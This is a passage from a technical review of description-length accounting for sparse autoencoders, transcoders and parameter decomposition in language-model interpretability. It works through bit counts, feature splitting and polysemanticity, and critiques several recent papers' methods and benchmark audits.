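The assumption of equal variances favours the SAE, because it makes the dense code as long as it can be for a given total variance. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A sender can therefore save bits by setting an error level, ignoring every direction whose variance is below it, and using ½ × log2(variance/level) bits for each of the others. Information theorists call this reverse water-filling, and *Structuring Sparsity* uses a smoothed version to calculate how many bits its codes and residuals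 take.

For an invented example, let 96 of the 768 directions hold 95 per cent of the variance, spread evenly among them. The sender ignores the other 672 directions, which uses up five of the seven percentage points of permitted error. Sharing the remaining two points among the 96 directions costs

96 × ½ × log2(95/2) = 267 bits.

The SAE's bits per token stay the same, since its L0 and its error come from measurements on real activations. It would use over 800 more bits per token than the dense code, so no amount of text would make up for the bits spent on the dictionary.

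| Comparison | Dense code, bits per token | SAE code, bits per token | Saving | Tokens needed to repay the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors, as in the paper | 5,376 | 1,405 | 3,971 | 34,000 |
| Equal errors, equal variances | 1,473 | 1,405 | 68 | 2 million |
| The same, with Bloom's unrounded figures | 1,440 | 1,413 | 27 | 5 million |
| Equal errors, equal variances, features unordered | 1,473 | 1,103 | 370 | 360,000 |
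| The same, with 95% of variance in 96 directions | 267 | 1,103 | −836 | Never |

GPT-2's variances can be more unequal than that. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held 97 per cent of the variance in the middle of GPT-2 on text from Wikipedia, because of a handful of enormous values at a few token positions. By our calculation, one number sent with about 2.3 bits of precision would then explain 93 per cent of the variance, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how GPT-2 handles language.

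This doesn't apply directly to Bloom's SAE, which was trained on activations from a different layer and on different text. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs with 64 active features, and these explain 99.6 per cent of the variance. Bloom's SAE explains 93 per cent at nearly the same sparsity, but that figure probably reflects a different treatment of the enormous values.

A more informative comparison excludes the dominant direction from both codes. Delisle and Tan's SAEs use 3,072 features and leave about 14 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. At 7 bits per strength and with the features unordered, we estimate that their code takes 893 bits per token. A dense code that assumes equal variance across the remaining directions takes 1,088 bits for the same error. The SAE code uses about 200 fewer bits, but the remaining directions surely differ in variance too, which would lower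 the dense code's figure.

Delisle and Tan also report that the SAEs reconstruct this remainder better than principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance, when both use 64 numbers per token. But the SAE uses more bits for the same count of numbers. An ordinary PCA code always uses the same 64 directions, so it only needs to encode the numbers themselves, which takes 448 bits at 7 bits each. The SAE needs about as many bits again to encode which features are active. With the same number of bits as the SAE, PCA could encode about 128 numbers.

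So these figures do not show that an SAE describes GPT-2's activations in fewer bits than an ordinary dense code with the same error. To find out, someone would have to measure the variances at the SAE's own layer and use them to calculate how many bits each code needs.

### A free dictionary rewards memorising

Although the dictionary's bits looked negligible at 300 million tokens, leaving them out would make the best dictionary one that stores all the data. With a billion activation vectors, for example, the dictionary could have an entry for each vector. Identifying an entry would take log2(1,000,000,000), or about 30 bits, and no bits would be needed for strengths or errors. Without the dictionary's bits, this code is nearly fifty times shorter than the SAE's 1,405 bits.

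But storing each entry takes 5,376 bits, and each entry serves a single token, so the total is about 5,406 bits per token, 30 more than sending the raw activations. Under this full count, the memorised dictionary is worth keeping only if nothing shorter is found, much like a lookup table in surprise accounting. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* counts only the active features, so by its measure the memorised dictionary would have a rate of one and no distortion. Excluding it would require a limit on the dictionary's size or a separate test of its features.

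GPT-2 itself is an even better free decoder. It computes the activations from the text, so a receiver who has the network needs only the text. Sending the text takes 15.6 bits per token if the code treats every token as equally likely, and about 4.8 if the code uses GPT-2's own predictions. The second figure is GPT-2's loss of 3.3 nats per token, converted to bits.

Counting the bits needed to send the network does not rule out this alternative. The smallest GPT-2 has roughly 124 million weights, or about 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. By our calculation, after a little under three million tokens, sending the weights and the text takes fewer bits than sending the SAE and its codes, and it reproduces the activations without the SAE's error. We think this is a problem for anyone who hopes that compression alone will pick out good explanations of activations, because with enough text the shortest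 available description is the unexplained network. Ayonrinde and colleagues can reject that description only because they also require that a reader be able to understand the features one at a time, a requirement that does not come from counting bits.

### When the dictionary's cost can be spread

Treating the decoder's bits as fixed and leaving them out is fair when the dictionary stays the same size as the data grow and is used for all of the data. Bloom's SAE meets both conditions on its 300 million tokens. The memorised dictionary fails the first because it adds an entry for every new token, so its bits per token never fall.

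Spreading the dictionary's bits over many tokens is also misleading when what is being explained is small. If someone uses the SAE only to explain what GPT-2 does on one document of 1,000 tokens, the whole dictionary takes 134,000 bits per token. Even if only 2,000 features fire in the document and the sender transmits just those, their vectors take about 10,750 bits per token, twice as many as the raw activations.

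If Bloom's SAE was public before the document was written, the dictionary can't have memorised the document, and both sides can reasonably treat the SAE as shared. Testing on new text therefore guards against memorising even when nobody counts the dictionary's bits. Choosing the dictionary's size still requires counting those bits, because a larger dictionary can keep giving small savings on new text that never add up to the bits needed to store it.

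Few measurements of compressed size include the dictionary. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) compressed a set of activations from Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and counted the autoencoder in the total. At layer 5, storage fell from 16,713 megabytes to 141. If the autoencoder had its default size and 32-bit weights, its decoder, which is the dictionary, took up about 67 megabytes, nearly half of the compressed total. The reconstructions were rough, with an average cosine similarity to the original activations of 0.68, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

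*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) uses a full count of bits to choose a block size. It studies networks that predict how a driving scene will develop, and describes their activations with blocks of directions, counting the bits as *Structuring Sparsity* does. A block size of 4 gave a shorter description than 8, 16 or 32 in every case tested. Since 4 was the smallest size tested, the best size may be smaller still.

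### Leaving out the strengths

Nearly a third of the 1,405 bits give the strengths of the active features. Making every feature either on or off would save those bits. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried this for a different reason. Many SAE features make sense only when they are strongly active. One feature in their small test model was strongly active inside the documentation of Python code, but weakly active in all sorts of unrelated text. They worried that exact strengths could carry information that no label accounts for, so they forced every strength to 0 or 1 to exclude it.

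Most of their experiments used transcoders, which have the same design as SAEs but learn to predict a component's output from its input. To score a feature, they had a language model write a description of it from examples, then tested whether the model could use that description to predict where the feature would fire. They trained on the language models SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, with a fixed number of active features per token.

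The average binary feature was easier to describe than the average continuous one. But the binary versions had larger reconstruction errors and damaged the model's predictions more when they replaced the original component. They also produced more features that fired extremely often. In one layer the most frequent binary feature was active on over half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, whereas no continuous feature was active on more than a tenth. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each feature fires, the binary versions of the smaller model often scored worse than the continuous ones.

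They hypothesize that information from the low strengths had moved into the frequent features. Bit accounting makes this plausible, because an on-off feature that fires on half of all tokens can carry one bit per token, about ninety times as much as one that fires on one token in a thousand. An unweighted average of interpretability scores weights these two features equally and so misses the shift, whereas a sum of entropies would have counted the extra bits in the frequent features.

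Quirke and colleagues call their main result negative and advise against binary coding for most purposes. They suspect that some uninterpretable mixture is unavoidable in neural activations, but the evidence for this is limited. On the larger model, binary features scored higher even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on one test and 0.70 to 0.67 on the other, although these scores come from a single training run.

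A binary code can also recover different strengths by using more features. Seven on-off features that point the same way, each twice as long as the one before, can represent 128 different strengths, but the dictionary then needs seven vectors instead of one. Cho and colleagues built a version that combines several on-off entries into one number before decoding, so that they share a vector. On layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, using two bits per number instead of one cut the reconstruction error by 30 per cent, and using four bits instead of one cut it by 40 per cent. If the error came only from rounding, three extra bits should shrink it about eightfold, so most of the remaining error must have some other source, and finer strengths would not remove it.

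Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing continuous and binary features in one dictionary, because some concepts vary by degree while others are either present or absent. A reader of Ayonrinde and colleagues' post had similarly proposed giving each feature its own precision. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that their entropy calculation already assigns at most one bit to an on-off feature and more to a feature with many different strengths. But they had rounded every feature to the same precision, so they used extra bits to encode fine differences in strength for features that needed only coarse ones.

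## Concepts that occur together: does the shortest description find the right features?

Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure for choosing an SAE adds up the features' entropies as if the features fired independently. But some concepts often occur together. Thunder is often mentioned with lightning, and every bird is an animal. An SAE can give two such concepts a feature each, add a third feature for the combination, or blend the two into one. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that counting bits instead of active features discourages needless combinations. But in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello conclude that if concepts occur together often enough, the most efficient SAE has to mix them.

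### Two concepts and a third feature

A wider SAE often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. It is useful when the narrow features capture a new distinction, but it seems wasteful in an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, where an SAE has dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

The toy model has two concepts, A and B, each simply present or absent. One SAE has a feature for each concept and turns on both when both are present. The other has three features, for A alone, B alone, and A with B, so at most one is active at a time. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The second always has a lower L0, because it uses one feature when both concepts are present, while the first uses two.

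A feature that is on with probability p takes

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

bits per input. The formulas are Ayonrinde and colleagues', and the numbers are ours. Suppose each concept occurs on 10 per cent of inputs. The two-feature SAE then needs 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. If the concepts are independent, they coincide on 1 per cent of inputs, and the three-feature SAE needs 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. It is sparser but has the longer description, so counting bits rules out the split. If the concepts coincide on 8 per cent of inputs, the three features need only 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685 bits, and the split wins.

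| A and B together | Features | L0 | Bits, each feature coded separately | Bits, all features coded together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs | A alone; B alone; both | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs | A; B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 |
| 8% of inputs | A alone; B alone; both | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 |

We calculate that the split becomes the shorter description once the concepts occur together on 2.5 per cent of inputs, which is a correlation of only about 0.16.

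The last column shows that the preference comes entirely from coding each feature separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues do so that a reader can understand each one alone. An input can contain neither concept, A alone, B alone, or both. Each SAE has exactly one code for each of these four cases, so sending the state of all the features as one message takes the same number of bits for either SAE. Coding the two features separately ignores the fact that A makes B more likely, which wastes 0.258 bits when A and B occur together on 8 per cent of inputs. Coding the three features separately ignores the fact that only one can be on at a time, which wastes at most 0.016 bits in these examples.

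The calculation also depends only on how often things occur. A red octagon is usually a stop sign, which deserves its own feature, while thunder and lightning are just two concepts that occur together. If the frequencies were the same, the calculation would give the same result for both combinations, although only the stop sign is a new concept.

### Animals, birds and trees of features

Some concepts occur together because one includes the other. An SAE trained for sparsity tends to represent animals with one feature for birds and another for all other animals, since these never fire together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this feature absorption. For example, a feature might seem to stand for cities in the United States but stay off for New York and Detroit, because those two have their own features.

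Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code instead. The sender first states whether the input contains an animal, and only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. Suppose animals occur on 10 per cent of inputs and half of them are birds. The two exclusive features need 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. The hierarchical code needs H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits. It is shorter even though its L0 is higher, at 0.15 against 0.10. (The paper prints the L0 of the hierarchical code as the probability of an animal plus the probability that an animal is a bird, which would give 0.6. The second term should be the overall probability of a bird.)

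Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the hierarchical code always takes fewer bits, but this can fail when a parent has two children. It holds for one parent and one child, because the bits for "animal" plus the bits for "bird, given an animal" equal the entropy of the two together, which no code can beat on average. Now suppose a third of the animals are birds, a third are fish and a third are neither. Three exclusive features then need 0.633 bits. A tree that codes "bird" and "fish" separately under "animal" needs 0.653, because it doesn't use the fact that no animal is both. Coding a single three-way choice under "animal" instead lowers the total to 0.627.

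*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE that could support such a choice. It has a small top-level SAE for general concepts and further autoencoders that refine them. Only a few of these further autoencoders are active for each input. The design follows earlier findings about how language models represent categories. For example, one feature marks the presence of a dog, and each breed is a point in a small subspace attached to that feature.

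A child feature firing only when its parent does is also weak evidence of a real hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, 2026) reports that this test often pairs features with unrelated meanings, and adds a second condition based on how the two features jointly reconstruct the activations. A hierarchical code saves bits from the firing pattern alone, so it would save bits on the unrelated pairs too.

An SAE has even more opportunity to split a concept that varies continuously. Earlier researchers found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that each respond to curves at particular angles. Ordinary SAEs fill in the angles these neurons miss, but they use a separate feature for each narrow range. *Structuring Sparsity*, which describes activations with blocks of directions, found that a single block responds to curves at every angle and that its coordinates encode the angle. The sender names the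 block once and codes those coordinates as a group.

The paper also tested blocks on synthetic data, where each sample was a sum of points from a few known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance that each shape contributed, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 per cent. The data had exactly the structure that blocks assume, so the result shows only that blocks can find such structure where it exists.

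### Several codes for one activation

Even after training has fixed the dictionary, there may be more than one equally sparse and accurate way to describe an activation, as with the two Gemma 2 codes mentioned earlier. Those two were almost identical. For a larger gap, suppose the third feature vector equals the second minus three times the first. Then

1 × first + 1 × second = 4 × first + 1 × third.

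If the labels were perfect, both sides would add up to the same meaning, but imperfect labels could give a reader two quite different explanations of one activation.

In practice, the SAE's encoder determines which code is used, but a different encoder trained for the same dictionary could produce the other one. Another option is to choose the code with the smallest total strength, which is 2 on the left and 5 on the right, but it is hard to justify using the total rather than, for example, the sum of squares.

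The remedy described earlier is to choose the code that needs fewer bits. Suppose that when the first feature is active, it has strength 1 half the time and strength 4 one time in 32. Strength 1 then takes 1 bit to send, and strength 4 takes 5. If the second and third features take the same number of bits to send, the left-hand code is 4 bits shorter.

But how common a strength is depends on which codes the sender has been choosing. A sender who always used the right-hand code would make strength 4 common, so it would take few bits to send, and the sender might then have no reason to switch. A fair comparison would count the total bits each policy for choosing codes uses over all the data, and two policies could still tie.

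### Why a small dictionary mixes concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello start from a known set of concepts and ask how closely an SAE's features match them. Their measure of polysemanticity, the mixing of several concepts in one feature, takes each feature's cosine similarity with every true concept and keeps the largest squared value. It then averages the shortfall from 1 over all the features:

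P = average of (1 − largest cos²).

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to P. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it contributes 0.5. A dictionary containing only copies of one concept would get a perfect score of 0, so P doesn't measure whether the dictionary is complete.

In the two-concept model, the features for A and B give P = 0. The split dictionary adds a vector equal to their sum, which raises P to 1/6. When the concepts occur together on 8 per cent of inputs, Ayonrinde and colleagues' rule picks the split dictionary, which is the more mixed one by this measure.

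By the first theorem, a stricter limit on P can't reduce the lowest rate that any SAE can reach within a given distortion, or the lowest distortion at a given rate. A stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger set that contains it. The proof needs no assumptions about concepts or networks, and it would work with any other property in place of P, even one that has nothing to do with meaning. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that requiring interpretability raises the lowest achievable rate or distortion.

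To make their estimate, Mencattini and colleagues add strong assumptions. The concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is either on or off. The SAE adds no constant vector to its output, and each feature either includes a concept fully or leaves it out. As before, they measure the rate by L0 and don't count the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

Under these assumptions, an SAE whose features each stand for one concept obeys a simple rule. For every concept in an input, it either turns on a feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or misses the concept, which adds 1 to the squared error. Rate plus distortion therefore equals the average number of concepts per input. (The rule assumes that features don't fire for absent concepts, which would only waste rate.)

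An SAE with mixed features can do better. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, but the SAE has room for only two features. One option is to represent B and C and miss A. Another is a feature that fires when A and B are both present and writes their sum, plus a feature for C. The first SAE errs whenever A occurs. The second errs whenever exactly one of A and B occurs. If p_AB is the probability that A and B occur without C, p_ABC the probability of all three, and so on, the mixed SAE has the smaller error when

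p_AB + p_ABC > p_B + p_BC.

The left side is the probability that A and B occur together, and the right side is the probability that B occurs without A. So mixing shortens the description when A is present more than half the times B occurs.

With the earlier numbers, and C also occurring on 10 per cent of inputs, the mixed SAE has a distortion of 0.04 and a rate of 0.18 if A and B coincide on 8 per cent. The single-concept SAE does worse on both, with a distortion of 0.10 and a rate of 0.20. To reduce its distortion to 0.04, a single-concept SAE would need a third feature and a rate of at least 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. Mencattini and colleagues call such an increase the rate tax on monosemanticity. If A and B coincide on only 1 per cent of inputs, the mixed SAE's distortion is 0.18, so it is less accurate than the single-concept SAE.

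The threshold of one half comes from the all-or-nothing assumption. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with a single feature on two concepts, where the second occurred 20 per cent of the time the first did and never without it. The feature still included the second concept, at about a quarter of the first one's weight. They call this feature hedging. An SAE without room for both concepts lowers its error by mixing a little of one into the feature for the other.

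The two papers also disagree about the cause. Chanin and colleagues blame correlation. Mencattini and colleagues reply that only joint occurrence matters, and their inequality supports them, because two independent concepts that each occur on 60 per cent of inputs satisfy it. But when Chanin and colleagues trained their one-feature SAE on independent concepts, it learned one of them cleanly. The constant vector that the SAE adds to every output had absorbed the average contribution of the other. Mencattini and colleagues set that vector to zero, so we suspect their conclusion would weaken for ordinary SAEs, which have one.

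### The simulation

Mencattini and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions. They allowed between 1 and 8 active features, varied the strength of a penalty on mixing, and repeated the runs with 7 random seeds. As the researchers had predicted, the best achievable combinations of rate and distortion got worse with a tighter limit on mixing.

The direction of this result was close to guaranteed, because a stricter limit can't give a better SAE when the best one is picked from a fixed collection. The size of the gap is informative, but its cause is unclear. The formulas assume that concepts don't overlap, but these 20 must, because at most six directions can be mutually perpendicular in six dimensions. Each sample contained only about 0.6 concepts on average. If the concepts occurred independently, we calculate that only 12 per cent of samples had two or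 more. Some of the mixing may therefore come from crowding in a small space rather than from concepts occurring together.

### Using the theorem to audit interpretability scores

Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) collects a set of these and applies them to more than 200 SAEs. For the automated interpretability score, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict where the feature fires, as in Quirke and colleagues' tests of binary features.

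Mencattini and colleagues reason that a faithful score should agree with their theorem. They take every pair of SAEs in which one is at least as good as the other on both rate and distortion, and better on at least one. By the theorem, the better SAE should be the more polysemantic of the two. They define V as the share of these pairs in which a score gives the opposite order, so a perfect score would have V = 0 and a random one V = 0.5.

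| Score | V, TopK SAEs | V, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

These are six of the nine scores, on two types of SAE trained on Gemma activations. Automated interpretability did worst on both, and Mencattini and colleagues conclude that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

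We don't think the audit supports that conclusion. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs under different limits, but the audit compares individual trained SAEs, which the theorem doesn't constrain. For example, a well-trained SAE may beat a badly trained one on rate, distortion and interpretability. The audit would count that pair against the score, even if the score was right.

Dictionary width is another problem. Among SAEs of the same type and width, those with fewer active features usually have larger errors, so neither SAE in a pair is better on both counts. Most pairs in the audit therefore probably compare a wide SAE with a narrow one. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and found that automated interpretability generally rose with width and that a lower L0 often helps interpretability. These two trends could produce most of the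 0.89. If so, the figure may reflect a real improvement, since Chanin and colleagues found that wider SAEs mix less of the concepts they have no room for into their features.

There are better reasons to doubt the automated score. A feature that fires only when thunder and lightning occur together is easy to describe and predict, so it could score highly despite mixing two concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also cites a finding that random features do as well on this score as trained ones.

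Chanin's own audit is more convincing because part of it uses synthetic data with a known dictionary of 16,384 features. Sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features can detect a given concept, tracked the match between learned and true features reasonably well. With four features per test, the rank correlation was between 0.65 and 0.76 on tasks involving concepts the SAE had room for. Spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier, did worse. At its usual setting, it ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Automated interpretability needs real text, so Chanin could not check it against the known dictionary. On SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, its score was consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.004 around a mean of 0.839 across five repeats on one SAE. But it could not reliably separate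 four variants of one SAE design, because variation between training runs and between checkpoints was larger than the differences between the variants.

### What changes if all the bits count

Counting bits would change the rate and how the dictionary is treated. Mencattini and colleagues' model limits the dictionary's size but does not otherwise penalize it.

In the extreme case, two concepts always occur together, on half of all inputs. One mixed feature has a rate of 0.5, while two single-concept features have a combined rate of 1. The difference in bits depends on the code. If the sender codes features separately, the mixed feature needs 1 bit per input and the two single-concept features need 2. If the sender codes them together, the two need only 1 bit, the same as the mixed feature, because the second is on exactly when the first is.

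In the three-concept example, mixing helps only because the SAE is limited to two features. A third feature would let it represent every concept separately with no error. At the size of GPT-2's activations, describing that feature's vector would take 5,376 bits once, and a concept found on 10 per cent of inputs should soon save more than that. If a concept is too rare to save that many bits, the shortest description might still blend it with another or drop it. Chanin and colleagues' results are consistent with width being important. In their toy models with correlated concepts, an SAE with enough features for all the concepts learned them correctly. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as the width grew from 128 to 65,536, although it never reached zero.

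Width alone doesn't remove the reward for splitting, since the two-concept SAE had room for every concept and the combined feature still gave the shorter description at 8 per cent. But telling the receiver that A and B often occur together exploits the overlap with fewer bits. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, so naming one takes 28 bits, and giving the probability takes another 12 or so. This note saves 0.258 bits per input, so it makes up for its roughly 40 bits after about 160 inputs. The extra feature vector saves 0.253 bits per input and needs about 21,000 inputs to make up for its 5,376 bits.

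Such notes break the rule that each feature has its own code length. Ayonrinde and colleagues already relax that rule for trees, where the code for a child depends on its parent. The features would keep their separate meanings, and a reader might find the list of common pairs useful. If we allow notes and count the dictionary's bits, the two single-concept features give the shortest description in our example, whether the concepts coincide on 1 per cent of inputs or on 8 per cent.

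We know of no one who has tested such a code on a language model's features. Karvonen and colleagues explored a description-length evaluation while building SAEBench, but it is not among the benchmark's eight metrics.

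## A small language model's weights: describing computation instead of activations

Even a perfect code for activations can leave out how the network computes them. Suppose two networks sort a list by different methods but hold the same sorted list in layer 8. An SAE trained on layer 8 would find the same features in both and use the same number of bits, because the networks differ only in the weights of their earlier layers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly says that reading a language model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

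Transcoders come closer, since they predict a component's output from its input. But a transcoder is a new network, often much wider than the component it replaces, and it may reach the right outputs in a different way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to know which weights to change to alter a model's behaviour, or how the model will behave on unfamiliar text. They split up the model's own weights instead.

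### Splitting the weights into simple parts

The approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), which used three requirements from the MDL principle to split a network's weights into parts. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part should be as simple as possible. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, one part should hold that fact, even if its weights are spread over several layers. Deleting that part should not affect the network's output on inputs unrelated to the sky.

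In that first method, every part was as large as the whole network, so it took too much computation to use on anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used much smaller parts and tested them by random deletion, again on toy models. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds deletions chosen to do as much damage as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the tables that turn tokens into activations and back, and decomposed the other 28 million weights, in 24 matrices.

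Each matrix turns one list of activations into another. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means that two lists of numbers, V and U, are enough to specify it. It measures how far the activations point in direction V, then writes that amount of direction U into the output. A 768-by-768 matrix contains 589,824 weights, but a rank-one matrix of the same shape needs only 1,536 numbers. VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder Δ:

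W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

The sum may have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network can pack extra operations into a matrix if it rarely uses them together. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. The average token needs 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent.

We can use these counts to roughly estimate the description's length. Each subcomponent has 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in the larger matrices of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), so all 9,972 together have between 15 and 38 million. The full decomposition may therefore be no shorter than the 28 million weights it describes. But describing a single token takes only 205 subcomponents, which have at most 0.8 million numbers, about 36 times fewer than the weights.

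### Testing whether a part is unused

For each token, every subcomponent has a causal importance between 0 and 1. If it is 0, one should be able to delete the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. If it is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. In general, the method may multiply a subcomponent with importance g by any number of the form

g + (1 − g) × r,

where r lies between 0 and 1, and the output should remain about the same. The remainder Δ always has importance 0.

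The requirement covers every combination of deletions because deleting all the unimportant parts at once is too weak a test. Two subcomponents might push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Deleting both would not change the output, but deleting only one would, so the model is using both.

The weaker test would also accept a lookup table. Someone could invent one part for each training example, built to give the right output on that example, and call all the other parts unimportant there. The outputs would match perfectly, although the parts would have nothing to do with the network's computation. This is like the dictionary that memorises every activation, but with weights. Leaving the other parts switched on reveals the problem, because they interfere with the output. The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output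 on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should still work on both.

The nearly 9,800 unimportant subcomponents per token are too many to try in every combination, so VPD trains on some deletions with r drawn at random and others with r found by searching for the values that most disturb the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the extra code length per token from encoding the original model's next tokens using the altered model's predictions, so it works as the residual code length.

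The main omission from the count of bits spent is the separate network that predicts causal importance from the model's activations. By our count, it has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices being decomposed. A sender could run this network without transmitting it and send only the names of the 205 subcomponents, which takes about 1,440 bits per token. But a receiver who wants to know which subcomponents the model will use on new text needs the network too, or has to find out by deleting subcomponents.

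Even the 1,440 bits are far more than the 15.6 needed to name any token in the model's vocabulary, so VPD is a poor way to transmit the model's outputs. Its bits are worth using only if the goal is to explain the model's computation.

### Why a frequently used part needs more bits

Keeping the number of active subcomponents low doesn't stop one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose it does one job on 500 tokens and the other on a different 500. Splitting it in two would leave the total uses at 1,000, so a penalty on uses doesn't favor the split. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when the activations pointed along V and another when they pointed the opposite way.

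They added a penalty on frequency, which they justify by the precision that each subcomponent needs. If b is the number of bits used for each number, the rounding error δ is about a × 2^-b, where a is a constant. On each token that uses the subcomponent, the error adds a divergence of about c × δⁿ, where c is another constant and n is a whole number. On other tokens it does no harm. If the subcomponent is used s times and the total divergence has to stay below a limit ε, then

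s × c × (a × 2^-b)ⁿ < ε,

which rearranges to

b > (1/n) × log2(s) + a constant.

The bits per number therefore grow with the logarithm of how often the subcomponent is used. If the decomposition matches the model exactly before rounding, the divergence is zero, its minimum, and small rounding errors normally raise it in proportion to their square, so n is 2. That gives the same ½ × log2 N bits that *Structuring Sparsity* uses for the numbers in a dictionary. A subcomponent used on a million tokens then needs about 5 more bits per number than one used on a thousand.

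Bushnaq and colleagues count these bits again at every use, so the penalty for each subcomponent grows roughly as s × log2(s). In training they use s × log2(1 + s), with a smooth substitute for the count s. In our example, the subcomponent with two jobs has a penalty of 1,000 × log2(1,001) = 9,967. Splitting it into two subcomponents lowers the total penalty to 2 × 500 × log2(501) = 8,969. If the model needed both halves on all 1,000 tokens, splitting would double the penalty.

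This preference depends on counting the bits at every use. If the sender transmitted each subcomponent only once, the combined one would need ½ × log2(1,000), or about 5 bits per number, while the two separate ones would need about 4.5 each, or 9 in total, so keeping them combined would use fewer bits. The derivation explains why frequent subcomponents need more precision, but it gives a reason for splitting only under the further assumption that each token gets its own self-contained description. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they found the penalty largely by trial and error. They also tuned how much it counts relative to the other training goals, so the training objective as a whole is not a number of bits.

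### Accuracy and feature splitting

Removing only Δ, with every subcomponent switched on, raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72 nats per token. Keeping only the subcomponents with causal importance above zero raises the loss to 2.94, an increase of a third of a bit. The original model reached that loss after only 11.8 per cent of its training compute.

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less at a given sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by counting active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP, or all the numbers in the active parts. The last measure is the closest to a count of bits.

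However, the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce activations layer by layer. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. The best raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders' performance depended heavily on their training conditions. Those that had always received the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders, while VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. A user who cares only about output under fixed conditions might reasonably prefer the transcoders, but their fragility suggests that they had not learned what each MLP does.

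VPD also seems to determine its own dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents fired at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

A second test for feature splitting measured how often one part of a small dictionary matched several parts of a dictionary eight times larger. Two parts matched if the directions they write to had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0 per cent of features had more than one match, compared with 2.7 per cent of subcomponents for VPD. We find this less convincing than the steady count. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the average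 similarity between a subcomponent's U direction and its closest counterpart in another run was only 0.48. Many VPD subcomponents may therefore have had no match, which would also keep the number with several matches low.

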